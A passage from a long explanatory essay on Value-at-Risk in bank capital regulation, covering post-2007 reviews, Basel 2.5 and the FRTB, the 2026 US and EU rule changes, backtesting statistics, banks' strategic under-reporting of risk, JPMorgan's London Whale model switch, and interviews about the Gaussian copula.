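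VaR came into wider use instead. In 2004 the SEC let the largest US investment banks replace its fixed capital charges with their own models, and estimated that their capital deductions would fall by about 40% on average. It had rejected a more refined capital rule in the early 1990s, partly because the rule would have reduced requirements too much. In 2004 European law gave it a reason to act, because US firms needed a group-wide supervisor at home to avoid one in Europe. In 2008 each of the five banks in the program failed, sold itself to another bank or became a bank holding company, and the SEC closed the program that September.

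### What official reviews found after 2007

In April 2008 the Swiss bank UBS published one of the most detailed accounts of how VaR went wrong, a report to shareholders on about $19bn of losses on US mortgages. Many of the losses came from the top slices of mortgage pools. UBS had bought protection against the first few percent of losses on some of these slices, and its systems then treated the positions as fully hedged, with a VaR of zero. If a bank held a $100m slice with protection on the first $3m of losses, a 30% fall in price would cost it $27m, but the position would use none of the bank's VaR limit.

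For the slices that did count, UBS's system chose the price history by credit rating, so an error in the rating caused an error in VaR. A slice rated AAA was given the price history of AAA securities, and the data went back five years, a period when house prices had mostly risen.

The rules also made it attractive to hold such securities for trading. For $100m of a AAA security whose price has a daily standard deviation of 0.02%, the trading-book capital requirement of three times the ten-day 99% VaR would have been $0.44m. In the banking book, the same security would have needed $1.6m at a 20% risk weight, nearly four times as much. Some trading positions also carried a surcharge for issuer-specific risks, which narrowed the gap. Pablo Triana, a finance professor whose book blames VaR for the crisis, told Institutional Investor that VaR had allowed banks to borrow up to a thousand times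 their capital against toxic assets. That ratio would require a daily standard deviation below 0.005%, or a hedge that the model treated as perfect, as at UBS.

Supervisors reached milder conclusions. The Senior Supervisors Group, which brought together regulators from the US and Europe, compared large firms in March 2008 and found that those that had coped better tended to use several risk measures and to question each of them. The British regulator's *Turner Review* of March 2009 went further. Adair Turner objected that banks estimated VaR from short periods of data, often a year, which makes risk look lowest just before a crash. Triana quotes his verdict that "it is clear in retrospect that VaR measures of risk were faulty". The report called for banks to hold several times as much capital against their trading books and for a fundamental review of regulators' reliance on VaR.

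The Basel Committee first changed the capital requirements. In July 2009 it observed that most banks' trading losses had been far larger than the minimum capital the rules required. Its revised rules, known in the industry as Basel 2.5, kept the VaR charge and added others. The stressed VaR charge uses data from a continuous twelve-month period, again with a multiplier of at least three. Another charge covers bond defaults and downgrades, and separate charges cover securitized products, such as slices of mortgage pools.

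The $1m portfolio had a VaR charge of about $22m. If prices moved twice as much in the stress period, the stressed VaR charge would add $44m, bringing the total to $66m. That 200% increase is close to the result of the Committee's 2009 impact study, in which the market risk requirement of participating banks rose by an average of 224%.

Triana asked why the Committee kept VaR if it openly accepted that VaR had "messed up". He proposed that banks keep using VaR for their own decisions but that regulators return to fixed charges, higher for riskier kinds of asset. The 2009 rules were a quick repair while the Committee prepared a larger one. Adding charges to an existing calculation took much less time than designing a new one, and banks already had the systems for the existing one.

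### Expected shortfall arrives, and VaR becomes the test

The larger reform was the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). In a May 2012 consultation paper, the Committee described VaR's weaknesses, above all that it ignores the size of losses beyond the cutoff, and proposed expected shortfall instead. The Committee adopted the standard in January 2016 and revised it in January 2019.

Under the new standard, a bank with an approved model calculates the 97.5% expected shortfall for a period of stress. It uses longer horizons for assets that take longer to sell, up to 120 days instead of ten. The multiplier drops from 3 to 1.5. Supervisors raise it if losses exceeded the 99% VaR on five or more of the last 250 days, and the full penalty applies at ten. They use VaR for this test because expected shortfall is harder to backtest.

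| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier on VaR, 1996 rules | Multiplier on expected shortfall, 2019 rules | Increase in the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | 1.50 | none |
| 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

The penalties are proportionally unchanged, so a bad run of VaR forecasts can still raise a bank's charge by a third. A trading desk also has to stop using its model and switch to the standard formula if its VaR forecasts have more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, in a year.

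### How much capital VaR still sets

Until the new standard applies, banks in the EU and the US calculate modelled capital under the 2009 formula, and VaR itself contributes a modest part. *The VAR-centric models that never were* uses quarterly data from 59 European and US banks going back to 2007. At the median bank, VaR's share of modelled capital was 19.9% at the end of 2024, down from a peak of 31.6% in the second quarter of 2020, when the worst days of the Covid-19 panic had entered the data. Market risk was only about 4% of large banks' total risk-weighted assets in 2017, so VaR probably accounted for less than 1% of the total.

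For the typical bank, VaR in its two forms still determines most of modelled trading capital. The largest part of modelled market risk outside ordinary VaR is stressed VaR, which is the same measure calculated over a past period of stress. Stressed VaR seldom fell below half of modelled market risk in the sample. If prices in the stress period moved k times as much as they do now, ordinary VaR contributes 1/(1 + k) of the two charges combined, or 29% when k is 2.5. In a new crisis, current prices begin to move as much as those in the old one, so k falls toward 1 and ordinary VaR's share rises toward a half, as happened in 2020.

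Stressed VaR prevents a quiet year from producing a tiny capital requirement, because a mortgage security that looked safe on data from 2006 looks dangerous on data from 2008. But stressed VaR still doesn't measure how large losses beyond the cutoff could be, and it protects only against dangers that resemble a past crisis.

The picture is different at some large dealers. Banks also hold capital for risks that their VaR models leave out, and at several US banks these extra charges are the biggest item. Subtracting the charges that the article reports gives an upper limit on what VaR and stressed VaR together can contribute:

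| Bank | Reported charges outside VaR and stressed VaR | Most that the two VaR measures can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| BOK Financial | 67.1% | 32.9% |
| JP Morgan | 61.9% | 38.1% |
| Banco BPM | 61.4% | 38.6% |
| Bank of America | 60.5% | 39.5% |
| Citi | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| Morgan Stanley | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| Deutsche Bank | 42.9% | 57.1% |

JP Morgan did more than any other bank to spread VaR, but most of its modelled trading capital now comes from other calculations. (At Banco BPM, the capital from other calculations is entirely a charge for defaults and downgrades, and at Deutsche Bank it is mostly that charge.) So regulators no longer trust VaR to capture most of the risk at the largest US dealers. At the median bank, the main change is in the dates of the data used to calculate VaR.

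Fewer banks may use models of any kind in future. According to *Can the US FRTB revamp make the IMA great again?*, a Risk.net commentary, most banks modelled their trading books before the 2019 standard because it lowered their capital requirements. Tougher supervisory tests and the cost of data have since deterred many of them. Wilkes (2026) reported in November, in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, that risk managers expect recent changes to bring only a small revival. A bank on the standard formula needs neither VaR nor expected shortfall to calculate its capital, so a wider move to the formula would do more to remove VaR from capital rules than any official finding against it has done.

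### The United States and Europe in 2026

The Basel Committee's members agreed to apply the new standard from January 2022, then postponed it to January 2023 because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan have since applied it. The United States first proposed its version in July 2023 and never finished it.

On March 19, 2026, the three US bank regulators again proposed replacing the VaR-based measure with one based on expected shortfall (Orrick, *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework*, 2026). The rule would apply to the largest banks and to others whose trading assets and liabilities total at least $5bn or exceed 10% of their total assets (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, *Regulatory Capital*, 2026). It is not yet final. On December 1, Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had told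 Congress she expected the Fed to vote by the end of the year. US banks will keep using VaR and stressed VaR until the regulators adopt the rule and it takes effect.

The EU wrote the new standard into law with a start date of January 2025, then postponed it twice, to January 2027. That used up the European Commission's power to postpone, as it acknowledged in *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. On June 4, 2026, it adopted a different measure. The rules will start on January 1, 2027, but a bank whose capital requirement goes up under them may cancel the increase. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) called this a three-year delay.

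The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) allows each bank to multiply its new requirement by its own factor, at most 1, to bring it down to the level of the old rules. If the old calculation gives €100m and the new one gives €130m, the factor is about 0.77 and the bank holds €100m. If the new one gives €80m, the bank holds €80m. The bank therefore holds roughly the lower of the two amounts, and it can reset the factor every three months until the end of 2029. To use the factor, it has to keep running and reporting the old calculation. Where the new standard requires more capital, VaR and stressed VaR will still determine how much banks that use models hold.

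Other parts of the relief make VaR more important even within the new calculation. The standard has a second test for trading desks, which compares the profits the risk model predicts with those the bank's pricing systems produce. The Commission would only monitor the results of this test until 2030, because desks had been failing it for reasons that might have nothing to do with the model. Backtesting against VaR would then be the main statistical test a desk has to pass. The Commission would also let banks calculate expected shortfall weekly instead of daily, but backtesting would still need a VaR figure for every trading day.

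Parliament and the member states had three months to object to the act and could extend that by another three. According to *EBA no-action letter and technical considerations* (Lovegrove, Born and Vester, 2026), the act was still under scrutiny on August 3. Counted from June 4, the extended period ended on December 4. Press and law-firm reports mentioned neither an objection nor publication in the EU's Official Journal, and the act enters into force only on the day after publication. Its final status was therefore unconfirmed on December 5, 2026.

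The Commission has not settled what comes after 2029. Wilkes (2026) reported on December 3 in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that the Commission would probably leave one of the temporary discounts, a 10% cut to the main part of the standard formula, out of its permanent reforms.

### Motives, stated and unstated

Regulators kept VaR in the rules despite knowing its defects. The Basel Committee listed the main ones when it adopted the measure in 1996, and in 2012 it said publicly that expected shortfall would be better. The Committee deliberately kept VaR for backtesting and gave a technical reason, so regulators may have thought it good enough for that purpose. That belief doesn't explain why they still used VaR for capital after 2012.

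The Commission gives competition as the reason for its 2026 decision. Banks sell derivatives across borders, and a European bank that must hold more capital than an American one for the same trade will lose business. The Commission never compares VaR with expected shortfall in the 21 paragraphs that justify its act.

Each regulator's best move thus depends on what the others do, as with the firms in the worked example, which would gain from switching together but not alone. But those firms all wanted to switch, whereas banks would face higher capital requirements under the new standard even if every country adopted it on the same day. ISDA, the trade association for derivatives dealers, estimates in *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) that the US proposal would raise market risk capital at the eight largest US banks by about 89% if they used only the standard formula, and by about 30% with the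 models that supervisors have approved so far. ISDA lobbies for these banks and they supplied the data, so the estimate may be high, but it shows how much they believe is at stake. In Europe, the banks' lobby AFME (2026) welcomed the multiplier on the day the Commission announced it.

For an ordinary portfolio, the gap between 97.5% expected shortfall and 99% VaR is a few percent, far too small to produce an 89% increase. The increase comes from other parts of the standard, such as longer horizons, extra charges for assets with few recorded prices, and the standard formula itself. Banks contest those parts, and the Commission softened them. VaR stays in use because it is the basis of the older, lower requirement, and a different old measure with the same low result would have stayed too.

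The next few years will help separate the two motives. If European regulators were only waiting for the US and Britain, they should let the multiplier lapse once those countries' rules are in force. If their main concern is the cost to banks, there will be pressure to extend the multiplier or make it permanent in some other form. The Commission has left both options open, since it also wants to reconsider parts of the standard that may be "too conservative".

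Official documents are a poor guide to what regulators thought in private. A regulator who gave in to lobbying would cite competitiveness or operational burden, and so would one who sincerely believed in those reasons. The documents also don't cover banks' daily use of VaR, which no rule fully controls. The Basel Committee doesn't publish minutes that would show which members, if any, argued for dropping VaR in 2009. The economist Charles Goodhart used the Committee's archive for a history published in 2011, but it ends in 1997, the year before LTCM failed.

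## Statistical tests: how wrong VaR was, and how banks could bend it

Regulators kept VaR as the test of banks' models partly because a VaR forecast is easy to check by seeing whether the loss exceeded it. But a year of results is too little to distinguish a good model from one that understates risk by a fifth, and banks short of capital seem to have exploited this.

### The Basel backtest

The procedure comes from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996).

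1. Each evening the bank's model produces a one-day 99% VaR for the positions it holds. (Capital requirements use a ten-day VaR, but a trading bank's positions change too much in ten days for a fair comparison.)
2. The next day the bank compares its profit or loss with the forecast and records any exception.
3. Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model produces 2.5 on average.
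4. The supervisor places the bank in a zone: green for up to four exceptions, yellow for five to nine and red for ten or more. The capital multiplier rises with each exception in the yellow zone and reaches its maximum in the red.

The Committee meant each increase to correct the error implied by the number of exceptions. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, which suggests that the bank's figure is really a 98% VaR. On a bell curve, the 99% VaR is about 1.14 times the 98% VaR, so raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 makes up the difference. A bank in the yellow zone can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound. In the red zone the increase is automatic, except in the rare case where an abrupt change in markets caused all the exceptions.

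### What 250 days can show

If each day's result is independent of the others, the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of biased coin flips. The Committee published the resulting probabilities of landing in each zone. The second column below assumes a bell curve.

| Share of days on which losses really exceed the VaR | How far the VaR is too low | Green | Yellow | Red |
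|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 0% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 12% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 19% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 25% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 29% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions by chance alone. A model that produces exceptions at three times the correct rate has about a 13% chance of producing four or fewer and passing. Moving the boundary reduces one error and increases the other. If the yellow zone began at seven exceptions instead of five, only 1.4% of accurate models would fall into it, but 37.5% of the inaccurate ones would pass.

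If losses are normally distributed, a VaR only 19% too low produces exceptions on 3% of days instead of 1%. (With the fat-tailed Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the VaR would be 31% too low.) A VaR that was a third of the correct figure would produce about 55 exceptions a year, which any supervisor would notice. To keep the chances of rejecting a correct model and of accepting the one with a 3% rate both below 5%, a supervisor would need about 600 days of results. By then the bank's positions, and probably its model, would have changed.

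The count also doesn't reflect the timing or size of exceptions. A bank with four exceptions in one week, each a loss of ten times its VaR, stays in the green zone, although the Committee advised supervisors to take the size of losses into account.

The test result also depends on what a bank counts as daily profit. VaR covers only losses on positions held overnight, but reported profit often includes fees and gains from trading during the day. The portfolio with a standard deviation of $1m has a correct VaR of $2.33m. If the bank reports $1.88m instead but earns a steady $0.45m a day in fees, its total loss exceeds $1.88m only when its positions lose more than $2.33m. It therefore shows exceptions on 1% of days and passes the test.

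The Basel Committee warned in 1996 that fee income could hide faults in a model. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks still validated their models against profit figures that included it, and estimated that this could lower their capital requirements significantly. Basel rules that took effect in 2013 require banks to exclude this income, according to *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014).

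### Too high in calm years, too low in crises

Banks rarely let outsiders see their daily VaR forecasts. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, obtained them for six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Across the six banks, losses exceeded VaR on 16 of 3,640 trading days, compared with about 36 expected from accurate models. At four of the banks, average VaR was 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss that was exceeded on only 1% of days.

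But 14 of the 16 exceptions fell between August and October 1998, around Russia's default. The exception rate was 3.6% in those three months and 0.06% in the rest of the period. One bank's worst loss was about sixteen times its VaR.

The paper also tested a rival method on the same banks. GARCH is a formula that forecasts tomorrow's volatility from recent volatility, and here it used only each bank's past daily profits and losses. It had no data on what the bank owned, yet it did about as well as models that tracked thousands of prices. It had 43 exceptions, a rate of 1.2%, which was close to the 1% target, and its VaR was lower on average than the banks' own. It also reacted faster. In the autumn of 1998, its VaR rose by between 80% and 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%. Even so, 20 of its 43 exceptions came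 in those three months.

Canada's six largest banks set their VaR too cautiously. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, against an expected 74. They estimate that the banks overstated VaR by between 19% and 79%, partly because they underestimated how far gains in one business offset losses in another. If two trading desks each have a VaR of $2.33m and their results are independent, their joint VaR is $3.29m, and adding the two figures overstates it by 41%. Tran, Gilder and Joseph, in *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, also found a tendency to overstate VaR at seven banks between 2001 and 2014.

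An inflated VaR raises a bank's capital requirement, so these findings count against the idea that banks always understate their risk. But the samples came mostly from calm years.

O'Brien and Szerszen followed five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007 the banks had almost no exceptions. Afterwards the rate was 2.7% to 4% at three of them and 5% and 10% at the other two. At those two, average VaR was no more than 30% of the loss that marked their worst 1% of days. Because the quiet years offset the bad ones, the rate over the whole period was not significantly different from 1% at four of the five banks. A supervisor who looked only at the long-run average would have passed those four, even though their models failed in the crisis.

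In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found the same pattern in a larger sample of exceptions, collected from the public filings of 16 banks in the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013.

| Banks | Exceptions in calm periods, as a share of days | Exceptions in crises |
|---|---|---|
| Six US banks (Berkowitz and O'Brien) | 0.06% | 3.6% (August–October 1998) |
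| Six Canadian banks (Pérignon and colleagues) | 0.03% | no crisis in the sample |
| Sixteen banks (Begley and colleagues) | 0.14% (2002–2006), 0.24% (2010–2013) | 2.4% (2007–2009) |
| Five US banks (O'Brien and Szerszen) | close to zero | 2.7% to 10% (from June 2007) |

VaR lags because banks calculate it from past market data. The banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study used about three years of data on average, and three of the five used plain historical simulation. Suppose a bank's VaR is $2.33m, based on the last 750 days, and volatility suddenly doubles. The correct VaR is now $4.65m. After a month, the data contain 21 turbulent days and 729 quiet ones, and the calculated VaR has reached only about $2.45m, so losses exceed it on 11% of days. After six months it has reached about $3.18m, and losses still exceed it on nearly 6% of days. The two worst banks had exception rates close to these.

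### Six methods, six answers

Supervisors could push banks toward methods that respond faster, but it isn't obvious which ones. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, applied six common methods to the shares of large US-listed financial firms from 1970 to 2012. On average, the day's highest 99% VaR figure was 2.26 times the lowest for individual shares and 1.76 times the lowest for the S&P 500 index.

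In calm markets the methods gave similar answers, but the ratio between their estimates rose with market volatility. For half of the firms, it went above 7.6 on at least one day. Backtesting does little to settle which method is right, because the methods differ most in crises, which are rare.

A bank can therefore lower its capital requirement without breaking a rule. At a ratio of 1.76, a requirement of $22m under the most cautious method falls to $12.5m under the least cautious. The least cautious method should eventually fail the backtest, but only after losses have exceeded the VaR often enough.

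### Under-reporting by banks short of capital

That delay saves the bank money. With a correct VaR, the example portfolio requires $22.1m of capital. A bank that reports a VaR 19% too low holds $17.8m and saves $4.2m at once. If it carries on, exceptions build up and its average multiplier settles at about 3.63, compared with 3.05 for an honest bank, which sometimes has exceptions by chance. The saving then shrinks to about $0.8m. Under-reporting therefore pays mostly in the first year, which suits a bank that is short of capital now and expects to raise more later.

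Begley and colleagues looked for this behavior by comparing each bank's equity at the start of a quarter with its exceptions during the quarter. Exceptions are a better clue than the VaR itself because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on one day in a hundred. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, against an average of 0.54. The estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for anything that affected all of them in the same quarter. They translate this into a VaR about 20% too low. A bank with almost exactly that error has a one in eight chance of passing the backtest for a year.

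The effect was larger at banks with big trading businesses and after a fall in the bank's share price. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers failed, a one standard deviation drop in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

A model that is slow to update could produce much of this even if the bank had no intent to deceive. Losses reduce a bank's equity, and an outdated model keeps producing exceptions in the next quarter if the bank's markets stay turbulent. To rule this out, the researchers used the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four or more exceptions in three quarters will probably end the year in the yellow zone whatever it does, so it has less to lose from another exception than a bank with three or fewer. Banks with four or more had 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for the rest.

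The comparison includes only 24 cases above the line. A bank with several recent exceptions is also more likely to have a slow model than a bank with none. The gap is about as wide among banks with two to seven recent exceptions (2.48 versus 0.50), which weakens the second objection but doesn't remove it.

Loans allow a cleaner comparison because, when several banks lend jointly to one company, each estimates the risk of the same loan. Any difference has to come from the banks. Plosser and Santos (2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for these shared loans, and that their estimates predicted the loans' interest rates less well. These estimates measure credit risk rather than VaR, but banks have the same motive to understate both, since lower estimates reduce the capital they must hold. Together, the two studies make it likely that some banks understated their risk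 when capital was scarce, but they don't show that most banks did so most of the time.

### JPMorgan's new model

In 2012 JPMorgan, the bank that had popularized VaR, changed its VaR model while one of its portfolios was over its limit. *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013), a letter from Senator Carl Levin to bank regulators, describes what his investigators found.

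JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. Late in 2011 senior management told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. Selling about a third of the portfolio would have reduced those assets by $10bn and the capital requirement, at the 8% rate, by $800m, but it would have cost the bank slightly more than $500m. The office tried to offset the risk by buying other derivatives instead. In three months the portfolio's face value grew from $51bn to $157bn. The trades, known as the "London Whale" trades because of their size, lost at least $6.2bn.

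In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row. On January 30 it adopted a new model that halved its VaR, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. This ended the breach and gave the traders room to take more risk. The bank later discovered that it had implemented the new model incorrectly and went back to the old one. Naked Capitalism's *Senate "Whale" Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) reports that JPMorgan did not get the required approval for the new model from its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* counts at least four VaR models for the portfolio after January 2012.

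The backtest would have been too slow to help. If the old VaR was right and the portfolio's results followed a bell curve, losses would exceed half that VaR on about 12% of days, and the fifth exception would come after about 41 trading days. Management stopped the trading 39 trading days after the switch, on March 23. The 1996 backtest also covers the bank's trading as a whole, so gains elsewhere can hide one portfolio's losses. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* now applies the test to individual trading desks.

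VaR had given the right warning in January, and a second measure did so a few weeks later. This was a separate model, required for JPMorgan's capital calculation, that estimated how much the portfolio could lose in a very bad year. At the end of February the estimate jumped to $6.3bn, almost exactly the eventual loss, but a senior risk manager in the office called the result "garbage". A more accurate measure would not have protected the bank, because managers were free to dismiss it. Levin therefore urged regulators to limit banks' discretion over their models and to reconsider letting a bank use one VaR model for its regulator and another for its own risk management.

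### Why expected shortfall is harder to score

A supervisor can compare two VaR models by scoring each model's daily forecasts and seeing which has the lower average score. The score is 0.01 times the gap between the loss and the VaR when the loss is below the VaR, and 0.99 times the gap when it is above. Raising the forecast by a dollar therefore adds one cent to the score on days when the loss is below it and takes off 99 cents on days when the loss is above it. These effects balance when losses exceed the forecast on exactly 1% of days, so a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true VaR.

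The statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that no score works this way for expected shortfall alone. Suppose portfolio A loses $10m on 5% of days, portfolio B loses $20m on 1.25% of days, and neither loses anything on other days. Both have a 97.5% expected shortfall of $10m, because each loses an average of $10m on its worst 2.5% of days.

Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the bank holds A or B. The bank loses $20m on 0.625% of days and $10m on 2.5% of days, so its expected shortfall is $12.5m. If there were a score on which the true expected shortfall always did best on average, $10m would be the best forecast for both A and B. It would then be the best forecast for the coin toss too, because the average score there is the mean of the averages for A and B. But the correct forecast is $12.5m, so no such score exists. VaR doesn't have this problem, because if A and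 B each had a 1% chance of losing more than some amount, the coin-toss portfolio would too.

Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that a supervisor can score the two measures as a pair. Let v be the VaR forecast, e the expected shortfall forecast and x the loss. One suitable score at the 97.5% level is

(v + max(x − v, 0) / 0.025) / e + ln e

The average of the part in the outer brackets is lowest when v is the true VaR, and its lowest value is the true expected shortfall, s. That leaves s/e + ln e, which is lowest when e equals s. A forecaster therefore gets the best average score by reporting both numbers truthfully, and a supervisor who wants to rank expected shortfall models has to ask for VaR as well.

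This is a technical reason to keep VaR, not a sign of entrenchment, since a regulator starting from nothing would face the same mathematical problem. But it applies to ranking models. To decide whether a single model is acceptable, a supervisor could compare the losses beyond the VaR with the expected shortfall the model had forecast. Data for that comparison are scarce, because only about six of 250 days fall in the worst 2.5%, and one enormous loss can dominate their average. The ranking problem also justifies only collecting VaR forecasts for testing, not basing capital requirements on them.

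Expected shortfall did not do well in the crisis data either. O'Brien and Szerszen found that before the crisis, their estimates of it for their banks were close to the actual average of the extreme losses, but during the crisis they were imprecise and too low. Danielsson, James and colleagues found that the gap between their six methods' estimates tripled under the expected shortfall calculation that the Basel Committee was then proposing. Most of the increase came from the calculation's use of overlapping periods of data, a fault that could affect VaR too.

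### Which uses the evidence discredits

The case for VaR is strongest on the trading floor. At four of O'Brien and Szerszen's five banks before the crisis, and at three during it, a higher VaR tended to precede larger daily gains or losses. The banks' own figures predicted the size of these gains and losses better than GARCH did, because they reflected each bank's current holdings. That supports Danielsson's view that VaR is useful for comparing traders. But Danielsson calls risk models mostly useless for dividing a bank's capital among asset classes, because they miss large events such as the sudden jump in the Swiss franc.

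VaR did much worse as a basis for capital requirements. The 1996 formula multiplies one-day VaR by 3 and by the square root of ten, or about 9.5 in total. At the two worst banks in the crisis, VaR was 30% or less of the correct figure, so the formula gave less than three times the one-day loss that they exceeded on 1% of days. The Committee had intended the multiplier of 3 to absorb errors in the models, and the errors at these banks used up more than two thirds of it. VaR was also a poor indicator of danger to the financial system, because it stayed low until the crisis began and then took months to catch up.

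Some of this blame belongs to the banks' methods, not VaR. GARCH gave a more accurate VaR than the banks' models in both periods, and expected shortfall would also have been too low if calculated from three years of data from quiet markets. On these results, changing the data and limiting banks' choice of model matters more than replacing VaR with expected shortfall.

The official test also gave supervisors little reason to doubt VaR in ordinary years. In 392 of the 445 cases that Begley and colleagues examined around the zone boundaries, the bank had recorded three or fewer exceptions in the previous three quarters. After 2009 the average fell to 0.15 exceptions per quarter, about one-fourth of what an accurate model would produce, and banks were again passing easily.

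## Interviews with people who kept using models they distrusted

Sociologists have asked some of the people who ran risk models whether they believed in them, which a count of exceptions can't show. The fullest study is of the Gaussian copula, the standard model for pooled debt. Several people who helped develop it were criticizing it before the financial crisis, but nearly every bank in the market kept using it during the crisis and afterwards.

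### What the Gaussian copula does

A bank that pools the debts of many companies and sells claims on the pool in slices can estimate each company's chance of default from the price of its bonds. It also needs to know how likely the companies are to default together, because that decides how safe the upper slices are. The Gaussian copula combines the separate chances into a joint estimate. The version that trading banks used most works as follows:

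1. Each company gets a random number from a bell curve. The number combines a part that all the companies share, which stands for the state of the economy, with a part of the company's own.
2. A company defaults if its number falls below a cutoff. The modeller sets the cutoff so that the company defaults as often as its bond price implies.
3. A figure between 0 and 1, the correlation, sets the weight of the shared part. At 0 the defaults are independent. At 1, equally risky companies all default together or not at all.
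4. The computer works out the pool's losses in each state of the economy and weights them by how likely that state is.

MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace the Gaussian copula model to Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician who worked out a simple version between 1987 and 1991 for use on loans. Around 2000 David X. Li, who had trained as an actuary, extended it to cover when companies default as well as whether they do. He borrowed the copula from actuaries studying "broken heart" syndrome, in which one spouse's death raises the other's risk of dying, and treated companies' defaults like the deaths of spouses.

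Vasicek's version has a formula. In a very large pool of equal loans, each with a chance p of default and a correlation ρ between any two borrowers, the probability that at most a share x of the loans default is N[(√(1 − ρ) × N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √ρ], where N is the cumulative normal distribution. If each loan has a 2% chance of default over five years, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation | Chance that more than 3% of loans default | Chance that more than 12% default | Chance that more than half default |
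|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.4% | almost zero | almost zero |
| 0.3 | 19% | 2.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The average loss is 2% of the pool in every row. A higher correlation shifts risk toward the top slices, and at 0.99 the pool behaves almost like a single loan.

Traders also ran the model backwards to find the correlation that would reproduce a slice's market price. If the model were right, one correlation would fit every slice, because all the slices depend on the same loans. But the top slice always needed a higher correlation than the middle ones, a mismatch traders called the correlation skew.

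If a correlation of 0.3 fits the price of a middle slice of the pool above, and lenders recover nothing from defaulted loans, the model's expected loss on the slice above 12% is about 0.18% over five years, or nearly 0.04% a year. One interviewee said no investor would read the documents and hire a lawyer for a return that small, but that about 0.1% "sounds kind of good". To get 0.1% a year, the modeller has to raise the correlation to nearly 0.5 for that slice alone.

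### Five opinions from before the crisis

The companion article *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports what the model's users thought of it. It draws on 114 interviews, mostly oral histories in which traders, brokers, regulators and others described their careers. Twenty-nine were with "quants", the modellers who build and maintain banks' pricing systems, and only eight of those took place before the crisis began in the summer of 2007. The researchers were asking how correlation became tradable, but five of the eight quants also gave an opinion of the model.

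Four of the five interviewees criticized the Gaussian copula. One was promoting a rival model and joked that the tape might run out before he finished listing the faults. The other three had contributed to the copula model. The fifth, a junior quant at a hedge fund, praised its speed and flexibility but conceded that it understated extreme events. He was testing a version with fatter tails.

The critics objected to the skew, which they could remove only by using a different correlation for each slice, and to the lack of a hedge to justify the model's prices. Under Black–Scholes, an option should cost as much as it costs to reproduce, so a trader can profit if the market price strays too far from that. The Gaussian copula came with no such argument, and nobody in the study thought the skew offered a reliable profit. Two of the model's developers said its prices held up because everyone used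 it. One critic called the model "fundamentally flawed" and agreed with those who saw it as "an elaborate interpolation".

MacKenzie and Spears concentrated on these five because anyone who spoke after the crisis had a reason to disown the model. But even the early interviews followed a smaller crisis in May 2005, which may have lowered interviewees' opinion of the model. By 2006 interviewees were also looking the researchers up online before they met. One explained the model's success by saying it "became performative", a term prominent on MacKenzie's website.

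Five people are too few to show how common such doubts were. Even if they had been a random sample of quants, four critics out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 28% to 99%. Interviews are better evidence of how a bank organizes its work and of the reasons its staff recognize. They cannot establish which reason was decisive, since a person with several reasons may not know which one mattered. The reasons in this study are somewhat more credible because they are unflattering, with several interviewees saying that bonuses depended on the model.

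### A common language, up to a point

Two pools of debt can differ in so many ways that their prices are hard to compare. Correlation gave traders a single number to discuss, as implied volatility did for options. A hedge fund manager described agreeing on a correlation of 12% at the end of the day, so that both sides could work out a fair price the next morning even if the market had moved overnight. This worked only if both sides used similar models, and one interviewee compared traders with different models to people speaking different languages.

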